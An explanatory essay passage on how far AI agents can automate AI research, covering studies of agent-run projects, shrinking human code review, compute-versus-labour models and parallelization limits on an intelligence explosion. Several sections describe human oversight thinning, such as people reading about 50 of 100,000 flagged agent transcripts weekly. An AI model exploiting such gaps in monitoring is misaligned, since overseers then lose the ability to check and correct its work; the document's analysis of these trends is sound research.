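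Independent evidence also suggests that agents can do engineering with little human help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on two complete research projects. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing on start-up. They needed a person's help with only one technical obstacle, a bug in the software framework they ran in. Beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators, who study AI agents, had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

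### Code review

When agents write most of the code, people have much more of it to check. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a batch of changes that a colleague reviews before it is merged into the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

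By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it compares each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

The company dealt with this mostly by having AI review pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%.

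But the company still merged nearly as large a share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes didn't rise. A shortage of reviewers therefore limits output only while a company insists on human review. This one relaxed the requirement without a sudden drop in quality, although the reversal rate is a coarse measure that doesn't count defects nobody has noticed yet or code that has become harder to maintain.

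Some AI developers seem to be making the same choice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests it comes from a few heavy users. Among "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

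Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and it too now uses AI to review every proposed change. According to a retrospective test, the AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents in the Claude service. Engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review evidently adds something to human review. The test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people now catch would get past the AI. People also see very little of what the company's agents do. According to Mint, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

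Reading what agents produce takes a lot of time even when the work isn't code. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an internal study that Anthropic published in October. Employees told the company that checking results and coordinating work were becoming substantial limits on using more agents. In some teams, reading everything from interactive sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week. If someone in that position had to supervise twice as much of Claude's work, they would have to leave some of it unread, even if they had no other duties.

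### From code to finished software

Developers still have to turn reviewed code into something people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

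| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next at 0.25, which implies stronger bottlenecks than most of the growth models assume. With that elasticity, Tadepalli's formula would cap output at about 22 times the human-only level when 90% of tasks are automated, instead of 366 times. This comparison is only suggestive, because the stages of a software project may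 complement one another more strongly than research tasks do.

Counting releases probably understates the gain, since a developer who puts twice as many features into each monthly release still makes one release a month. But Demirer and colleagues also found that in four large app marketplaces, the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase, even though most of the marketplaces had more new apps. Either the additional apps were poor or people take time to find them.

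An AI company can use a better training algorithm itself instead of finding customers for it, but putting the algorithm into use is a comparable last step. OpenAI's researchers have to test an improvement at scale and then combine it with others in a core training run, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any point can delay the whole process.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents two projects that had no automatic score. Each was the central question of a paper that its authors had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data meets data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and chip time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as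 they would any conference submission.

They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the ones the authors had first considered. They then dropped these hypotheses too soon, after testing them on small datasets they had invented or picked by hand. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on tabular data tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

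Criticism didn't help the agents much. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

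A company with many copies of an AI could use a reliable AI reviewer to pick out the copies' best work, but Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their reviewer was reliable. Neither agent wrote a good paper, so the reviewer may reject all papers, including good ones.

The same Opus 4.8 came close to the expert baseline in TasteVal, where it could check its score after each experiment. Anthropic got a similar result in April 2026 with Claude agents working on how to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of a performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents seem to do much better when someone else has defined success.

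Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. They had also spent months on these questions, and a skilled researcher with only six days might not have produced an acceptable paper either. But a skilled researcher would probably have used more of the available money and kept to the conference's page limit, which both agents exceeded. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software, that agent failed in nearly all the same ways. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the rejections are better evidence about mid-2026 than about the end of the year.

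### Choosing what to work on

People gave the agents in that study their research questions, as they mostly do for agents at OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't prove that AI would choose research questions badly. A company may want people to decide what to build and whether to release it even if an AI's judgement is equally good, because somebody has to take responsibility. The best independent evidence of a gap in ability is still the TASTE study, where models scored poorly at choosing between research proposals.

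Faster execution has made these choices more pressing. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. When building a tool took a month, few people proposed one without a good reason. Now an agent can build one in a day, and someone has to decide whether to spend more time or chips on it.

The internal study also found that the share of junior people among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. The company says that independence and the ability to make decisions matter more when it hires. Anthropic was growing quickly over the same period, so AI may not be the main cause. If other companies do the same, fewer beginners will get the experience they need to become experts, and the shortage of experts could get worse as long as AI can't do their work.

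### What METR could publish

Most of the detailed evidence about work inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described this evidence as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. Company surveys are especially hard to rely on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

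METR later got a much closer look, with access from August to October 2026 to Anthropic's training information, results from unreleased models and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR found researchers using the models mainly as assistants rather than as replacements. Progress came mostly from people working with AI's help, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more. This fits Anthropic's index, in which Claude works under close direction on most tasks.

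In informal Slack polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. People may overestimate how much AI helps them. It is also possible that they do finish their own tasks much sooner, but the results then wait for review, chips or a decision.

METR probably has the best independent evidence on which of these is right. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A commentary by thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions cover METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks. Outsiders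 therefore can't check how much review and human judgement were slowing Anthropic down.

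## How AI labour differs from human labour

Copies of an AI can work much faster than people, they all gain a new skill at once, and they learn very little from experience. They also run on chips that the company could otherwise use for experiments. Growth models usually measure AI labour in human researchers, which treats each copy like a human employee.

### Speed and working hours

A copy of an AI can work all 168 hours of a week, while an employee works about 40. Nine copies of Claude spent a total of 800 hours studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, at a cost of about $18,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). If all nine worked at the same time without a break, each did more than two 40-hour weeks of work in under four days.

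Copies may also come to think much faster than people. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) suppose that copies as good as the best human researchers would work 50 times as fast as a person. A factor of three comes from working day and night, and the remaining factor of about 17 comes from faster thinking, better coordination and handing easy tasks to weaker models.

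This is a forecast, and the speed of today's copies depends on the task. Claude took two hours to find a bug that Anthropic would have expected to take two to three days to find. But Epoch AI assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, and a copy that writes ten words a second is only about 1.6 times as fast as that.

A company usually gains more from making its researchers faster than from adding researchers. Fifty people may duplicate one another's work, and they can't start a step that depends on a result they don't have yet. One researcher working 50 times as fast has neither problem. With a duplication exponent of 0.4, which Greenblatt considers about the harshest anyone has proposed, having 50 times as many researchers helps only about as much as making the original researchers five times as fast.

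Experiments don't run faster when the researcher thinks faster. For a copy that works at 50 times human speed, waiting a week for a training run is like a person waiting nearly a year. The copy can plan or work on something else in the meantime, but it can't learn from the result any sooner.

### How copies gain and keep skills

When a model learns to lead a large pretraining run, every copy of it can do so, whereas training an employee gives the company only one more person with that skill. Training the model may cost far more than training the employee, but the company pays for it only once, however many copies it runs. A shortage of experts in a skill therefore ends when a single model acquires that skill, provided the company can afford to run enough copies.

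Skilled people are much harder to multiply than AI models. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a future AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers. After years of aggressive hiring, it might employ a fifth of the thousand best people in the field, and most of its other staff would be typical tech employees. Higher salaries would attract few better people and none who think many times faster. A company with an AI model as good as the best researchers could use it for every job, including those that top researchers wouldn't take, such as watching a training run overnight.

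Switching to a new model also improves the whole AI workforce at once, while human staff improve gradually as people learn and the company hires. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 used experiment compute nearly three times as efficiently as Opus 4.8. A company that switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 would get that improvement in every copy on the same day, at least on work like TasteVal's.

Copies also don't resign. Thinking Machines Lab lost key people to OpenAI, but a rival can't hire a copy away. The rival has to train a comparable model, buy access to one or steal the weights. New copies need no general training, but each starts out knowing only what the company gives it to read about the current project. Copies read quickly, so good notes help a lot, but experts leave much of what they know unwritten.

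The greatest disadvantage of copies is that their weights don't change while they work. A copy can use a discovery while it remains in the text the copy is working from, and can pass it to other copies in a note. But a person who spends three months on a hard problem usually becomes a better researcher, whereas a copy still has the weights it started with. The start-up Noeri, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, describes most AI as "trained once and then frozen". Noeri has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since it has raised $110 million to develop models that keep learning after deployment, but the description is fair.

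AI labour therefore does most of its learning between models. A company can train the next model on records of what thousands of copies tried, so that every new copy benefits from all of that experience. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) suggested organising many copies to produce better work together than any could alone, then training the next model to imitate that work.

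This might pass on easily checked skills more readily than research taste, because the records would show which experiments the copies chose, but often not whether a different one would have been better. If taste goes out of date as quickly as some researchers think, a model's judgement also gets worse between training runs, while human researchers keep learning.

### How chips supply labour

A company with a model that can do research gets more labour by running more copies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies as:

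N = A K / c

K is the computing power the company sets aside for running copies, c is the amount one copy needs, and A is the efficiency of the company's algorithms. The company can double its workforce by doubling K or by finding algorithms that run the same model with half the computing power.

Greenblatt and Lifland suppose a company has the equivalent of 10 million H100s and uses a fifth of them to run AI researchers. If a copy working at human speed needs a fifth of a chip, the company can run 10 million copies, or 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed on about ten chips each. A fifth of an H100 is within the range they give for the computation in a human brain. They acknowledge that the first models to match the best researchers may cost more to run, so their example applies after costs have had some time to fall.

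*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. That is about three times the estimated combined staff of all the frontier AI companies in late 2025. According to Mint, the count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the company's total may be higher.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday suggests a much smaller AI workforce than Anthropic's figure does. It comes to about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. Anthropic may use many more agents, or the two companies may count agent time differently. For example, a company could count an agent that waits ten hours for a training run to finish as running for all of that time or hardly any of it. Neither figure measures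 how much the agents get done, and both are far below the millions of expert-level copies in forecasts.

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing power a day to run these agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts exceed $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it could have sold some of that capacity. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

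Copies also compete with experiments for chips. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Chips for the same kind of work on other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. A company in this position has few idle chips for extra copies, so each copy it adds reduces the compute available for experiments or the number of customers it can serve.

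More labour can still lead to more experiments if researchers are short of time to set them up. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as agent use grew. OpenAI's stock of chips had grown too, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI thinks compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### Three imaginary companies

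Greenblatt and Lifland use a thought experiment to estimate how much full automation would speed up research if the company had no extra chips. The figures in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* are:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Typical mix, with some of the best | Level of the world's 100 best |
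| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | 10 million years | 10 million years | 10 million years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company that runs 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed for one calendar year, so each copy gets 50 years of working time. The number of chips differs between the three companies so that each has the same total chip time.

SlowCorp has fewer and weaker researchers than NormalCorp, and they have one week to work instead of a year. Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp would make at most a tenth as much progress as NormalCorp, even with the same total chip time. The difference between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is similar or larger, so he expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

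The argument is aimed at people who think that a shortage of compute would leave a large number of AI researchers with little to do. If they are right, labour matters little compared with compute, and SlowCorp should do almost as well as NormalCorp, but few people believe it would.

Greenblatt allows for the possibility that each extra researcher may add less than the one before by comparing a 50-fold increase in staff, from 4,000 to 200,000 people, with only a fivefold decrease, from 4,000 to 800. This amounts to a duplication exponent of 0.3 for the increase and 0.7 for the decrease, so either change alters progress about threefold.

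He also asks readers to imagine aliens who have as many chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are as good as the median researcher at our companies. NormalCorp would look to them the way the automated company looks to us. They could argue, as some people do about AI, that faster and better researchers would soon run out of useful experiments, and they would be wrong. We might be wrong for the same reason, unless we can show that extra speed happens to stop helping at about the human level.

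### Whether the steps are really alike

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of automation because of how it treats the best researchers. SlowCorp has nobody better than the median, so it has none of NormalCorp's top researchers. AutomatedCorp has many more top researchers than NormalCorp, but none better than NormalCorp's best. If a few top researchers supply most of the important ideas, losing them all would hurt much more than having 200,000 of them would help. Greenblatt acknowledges this problem, but he wanted to keep the comparison within the range of human ability. He could otherwise have made the gain match the loss by giving AutomatedCorp researchers who exceed today's best by as much as today's best exceed the median.

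He also concedes that a week is an unnaturally short time for people to do research. Getting started takes up a larger share of a week than of a year, so the comparison makes SlowCorp look worse than a fair one would.

One commenter on *Slow corporations* objected more generally that today's methods suit something like NormalCorp's ratio of 2,500 H100s per researcher, not SlowCorp's 625,000. SlowCorp couldn't even finish a normal pretraining run in a week. If AI research had always had so many chips and so few people, companies would have learned to train models in a day and to automate the search for good settings. A fair version of SlowCorp would come from that world, but the commenter had no intuition about how well such a company would do, and the argument depends on having one. The problem is much smaller for AutomatedCorp, whose researchers have 50 years to adapt.

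Economists might object that a company already chooses the mix of researchers and chips that suits it best, so losing researchers could do great harm even if adding more did little good. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will grow much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water won't help much. Greenblatt replies that the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and remained useful even though the number of researchers grew far more slowly. There is therefore probably no narrow range in which the two inputs have to match.

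The reply is that the largest models have grown too. If a company has a thousand times as much compute but its best model takes a thousand times as much to train, it can't run more experiments at close to full size than before. Perhaps what matters is the number of these large experiments, which hasn't grown anything like ten-million-fold. In that case, the history since AlexNet is weak evidence about what happens when a company has far more researchers per experiment.

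Greenblatt thinks this view is right only if small experiments are nearly useless for improving large models. He also suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. It could plan a final training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of the largest run it might be able to do, and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that the smaller run would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which a company working 20 times as fast could recover fairly quickly.

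The commenter who raised the problem accepted that this could work. But he doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of 2019's GPT-2 would have led to reasoning models or to training on human feedback, because models that small aren't capable enough for either to work. Another commenter guessed, without inside evidence, that companies test new training methods at no less than about a hundredth of the final scale before relying on them. The disagreement depends largely on how well results from small models carry over to large ones, which probably differs between kinds of improvement.

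### The evidence from company spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and research compute from what AI companies bought as prices changed. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with experiments will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs both will keep the ratio nearly the same. In their first model, this gives:

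ln(K_res / H) = σ ln(w / r) + constant

K_res is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. A σ of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2% more compute per employee.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations that each describe one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook and chip prices from rental rates. They took some wages from financial statements and estimated the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites.

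The first model gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute appear to be good substitutes. A second model replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute needed to train a frontier model. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

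Suppose research gives equal weight to labour and experiments, and a company gets a thousand times as much labour but no more compute. Its total research effort would rise about 330-fold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, were 2.58. It would only double if σ were 0.5, and wouldn't rise at all if σ were zero.

The two models lead to different conclusions from the same spending data. Companies have spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. One model uses the price of a given amount of computation, which has fallen steeply. Buyers tend to spend a larger share on something that gets cheaper only if they can use it in place of other things, so the growing share suggests that compute can replace people. The other model uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which has risen faster than wages because frontier models have grown so fast. Buyers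 tend to spend a larger share on something that gets more expensive only if they can't easily do without it, which suggests that people can't replace these experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and methods.

| Version | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
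| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89. At any value below 1, a fixed amount of compute would eventually limit research however many copies a company ran. The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is therefore less secure than the main estimate suggests.

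The second estimate has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year, so the data can't be used to estimate the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

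They don't choose between the models. The first has somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed the answer completely. Both models also rely on data from a period when people did nearly all the research, and both treat all researchers as equally good. They are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold and also became faster and perhaps better.

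Whitfill and Wu think a software intelligence explosion is implausible if σ is below 1. Extra copies would soon stop helping, so progress could keep accelerating only if better algorithms made new ideas easier to find. But then progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, and they doubt that it would.

But in their equation for this case, better algorithms increase only the number of copies. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Greenblatt supposes that by the time AI matches the best researchers, a company could train a model about as good as GPT-4 in a week on 100 H100s. If both copies and experiments become more plentiful as algorithms improve, a low σ no longer stops progress from accelerating. However, the company would have to use some of the freed compute to run more experiments. If it used all of it to train a more capable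 frontier model, near-frontier experiments would remain as scarce as before.

### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about an extreme case. Each employee is replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each working 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. The scenario generously assumes that running the copies takes no chips away from experiments, and that the supply of chips for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate.

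Most of the researchers said the time experiments take to run would be the main limit. One said experiments were already queueing for compute, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Forethought summarises their estimates as progress becoming 2 to 20 times as fast. The most cautious researcher thought the company would make three years of progress in two years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in three. Another thought that three years of progress would take less than four months but ten years would take three or four years, so most of the acceleration would be temporary.

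Even the highest of these estimates is far below 900, so all five researchers expected strongly diminishing returns to labour. But the sample is tiny, and the interviewers found the researchers through their professional networks. Forethought considers their views most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress. The researchers were also guessing about a situation nobody has observed, more than two years before companies ran tens of thousands of agents.

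Estimates differ on how much progress speeds up when labour does. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that it would need AI to raise the productivity of its staff about ten times as much as it had so far to double the overall speed of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) puts that at about a 40-fold speed-up in labour and argues that the effect would be much more than a doubling. Redwood's guess is that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double the speed of progress.

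### Getting more from each experiment

Some of the researchers Forethought interviewed thought that copies of an AI could partly overcome the shortage of experiment compute by using it better. Copies could watch every run and stop it as soon as it was clearly failing. They could also prevent subtle mistakes, such as running a flawless experiment to answer the wrong question. With plenty of time to think, they could work out when a small experiment would do instead of a large one.

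The researchers disagreed widely about how much this would help. Two thought that better design would make experiments at most 15% faster, while two others expected at least a twofold speed-up, and perhaps four- or fivefold. Estimates of the speed-up from using smaller experiments ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, so copies might gain a lot by finding more of those.

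TasteVal gives some support to the optimists. In that study, Opus 5.5 used experiment compute more efficiently than the best human attempts, so the experts were evidently not close to the limit of how efficiently it can be used. Opus 5.5's advantage may be smaller for experiments that take thousands of chips.

The improvement in TasteVal came from a better model, and running more copies of a weaker one wouldn't necessarily produce it. When experiment compute is the main limit, extra copies mostly add ideas that the company can't test, but a copy with better taste still helps.

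More copies of a mediocre model should help most where each test needs little compute. One Forethought researcher said that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular purpose) uses so few chips that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of compute does. The same researcher thought that abundant labour could find better prompts and better software to run around a model. The researchers were less sure about small experiments meant to improve large models. Training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models could discard a method that would work on its large ones.

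## How far research can be divided among copies

A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can use a discovery once one team has made it. A company that doubles its researchers therefore doubles its progress only if it can find different useful work for them, whereas it can double its output of goods by building a second identical factory. Finding enough different useful work for a million copies of a model could be harder than getting the copies.

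The growth equation allows for this through the duplication exponent, λ. A hundred times the research effort makes progress 10 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and about 32 times as fast if λ is 0.75. To make progress a hundred times as fast, a company would need 10,000 times the effort if λ is 0.5 and about 460 times if λ is 0.75. Forecasts of what millions of copies could achieve therefore depend heavily on λ.

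### Where estimates of λ come from

Economists estimate λ by comparing past research inputs, such as spending or the number of full-time researchers, with outputs such as patents or productivity. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys these methods and cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs.

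It is often unclear which research inputs to count. In computer chess, a narrow measure would include only the people working on the leading programs, while a broad one would include everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow measure can grow much faster than the broad one. Programs may also improve because researchers have more compute for experiments, so an estimate that leaves out compute would overstate the researchers' contribution.

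Research output is no easier to measure than research input. Economists can't observe an economy's productivity directly, so they infer it from models, and different models give different histories. Erdil and colleagues suggest that a measure of research input should at least let the data rule out λ = 0, the value at which research effort makes no difference, but often no available measure passes this test.

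Even with better data, a history of steady growth would give only the ratio of λ to β, not either number. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the growth equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The same history would fit equally well if both λ and β were 0.5 or if both were 0.25. But automation could suddenly raise research effort, and a hundredfold rise would make progress 10 times as fast in the first case and about 3 times as fast in the second.

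### Trammell's ceiling

The growth equation implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, however low λ is. Philip Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, he gives the example of trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

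Trammell calls the means of dividing research, carrying it out, coordinating it and putting the results back together "parallelization technology". Useful research effort is then whichever is smaller, the raw effort or the amount that this technology can absorb:

useful effort = min(R, P)

R is raw research effort, and P is the most effort a company can use at once. Suppose the company can coordinate at most 100,000 equally good copies. At λ = 0.5, going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 makes progress ten times as fast. Under the standard equation, going from 100,000 to a million would make progress about three times as fast again, but under Trammell's limit the extra 900,000 copies would not speed it up at all.

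Extra effort beyond P does not help at all, so this is a ceiling rather than a diminishing return. The ceiling in Tadepalli's model disappears once AI can do every research task, but this one would remain, because even a million copies that are expert at everything still have to divide the work among themselves.

Better tools can raise the number of copies that can usefully work on a project at once. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents lets a project use more copies. But developing such tools is itself research, and only so many researchers can usefully work on it at once. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of human researchers. If so, past growth gives little information about how many copies a company could use if their number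 suddenly increased enormously.

In practice, the benefit of extra copies would probably fade gradually instead of stopping at an exact number, as it does in the model. A company far past that number would still gain very little from adding more. Making each copy better would still help, so a low limit on useful copies would make the quality of researchers more valuable relative to their number.

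### Three cases for an intelligence explosion

Suppose AI does all the research, and better AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Trammell distinguishes three cases according to how quickly parallelization technology improves:

1. It improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The company can use all its new researchers, and the standard model's prediction of an explosion still holds.
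2. It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier advances. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

To illustrate these cases with the growth equation, let λ be 0.5 and β be 0.25, and suppose that each fourfold improvement in AI quadruples the raw research effort. If the company has already reached the ceiling, further progress depends on how much each fourfold improvement raises the ceiling.

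| Rise in the ceiling | Growth rate after each fourfold improvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.41 times as high | Explosion at full speed |
| 3 times | 1.22 times as high | Slower explosion |
| 2 times | Unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times | 0.87 times as high | Growth slows down |

If the first fourfold improvement takes a year, any number of them would fit within about 3.4 years when the ceiling quadruples each time, and within about 5.4 years when it triples. In both cases, growth would be explosive until physical limits stopped it. When the ceiling only doubles, every fourfold improvement takes a year, so growth is steady.

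People who expect an explosion often point out that AI algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Trammell agrees that this matters, because his model would predict no explosion on a fixed stock of chips if algorithms had improved more slowly than inputs grew. But an explosion also requires the ceiling to rise quickly enough, so faster improvement alone doesn't settle the question. Hardly anyone has tried to measure how quickly the ceiling rises, and Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will necessarily delay an explosion.

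### Experiments that must happen in order

One of Trammell's two limits is serial depth, the number of steps that have to wait for earlier steps to finish. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people can fill in different squares at the same time. In a hard one, each square may depend on the one before, so extra people mostly wait, even if the puzzle takes no more total work than many easy ones combined.

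Training a large model has the same problem. Each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so a company must do them in order. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can now take three months or more. If each new generation of AI needed a three-month run that couldn't start until the previous one finished, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however many copies it had.

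A company can partly avoid this by repeatedly training the same model further instead of starting from scratch. More efficient training would also let it reach a given level of ability sooner, and faster chips would shorten every step. Chan and colleagues don't know how much these methods can help, and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes limit progress.

Choosing experiments can also require many steps in sequence. Suppose a project involves 20 yes-or-no decisions, each requiring a one-day experiment whose design depends on the previous result. One team can finish in 20 days. Finishing in one day would mean testing every combination at once, which would take about a million experiments. With 40 decisions, it would take about a trillion. In Trammell's extreme version, each weight in a 10-trillion-parameter model can take only two values, but there are still 2 to the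 power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

But if the 20 decisions don't affect one another, the company can finish in a day by running only 20 experiments at once. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem that is serial in the worst case may be easy to divide in most real cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Serial depth therefore limits AI research more if its discoveries depend strongly on one another. In an accompanying paper, Trammell suggests studying past improvements to the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, to see which ones researchers could have found at the same time.

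### Coordinating the copies

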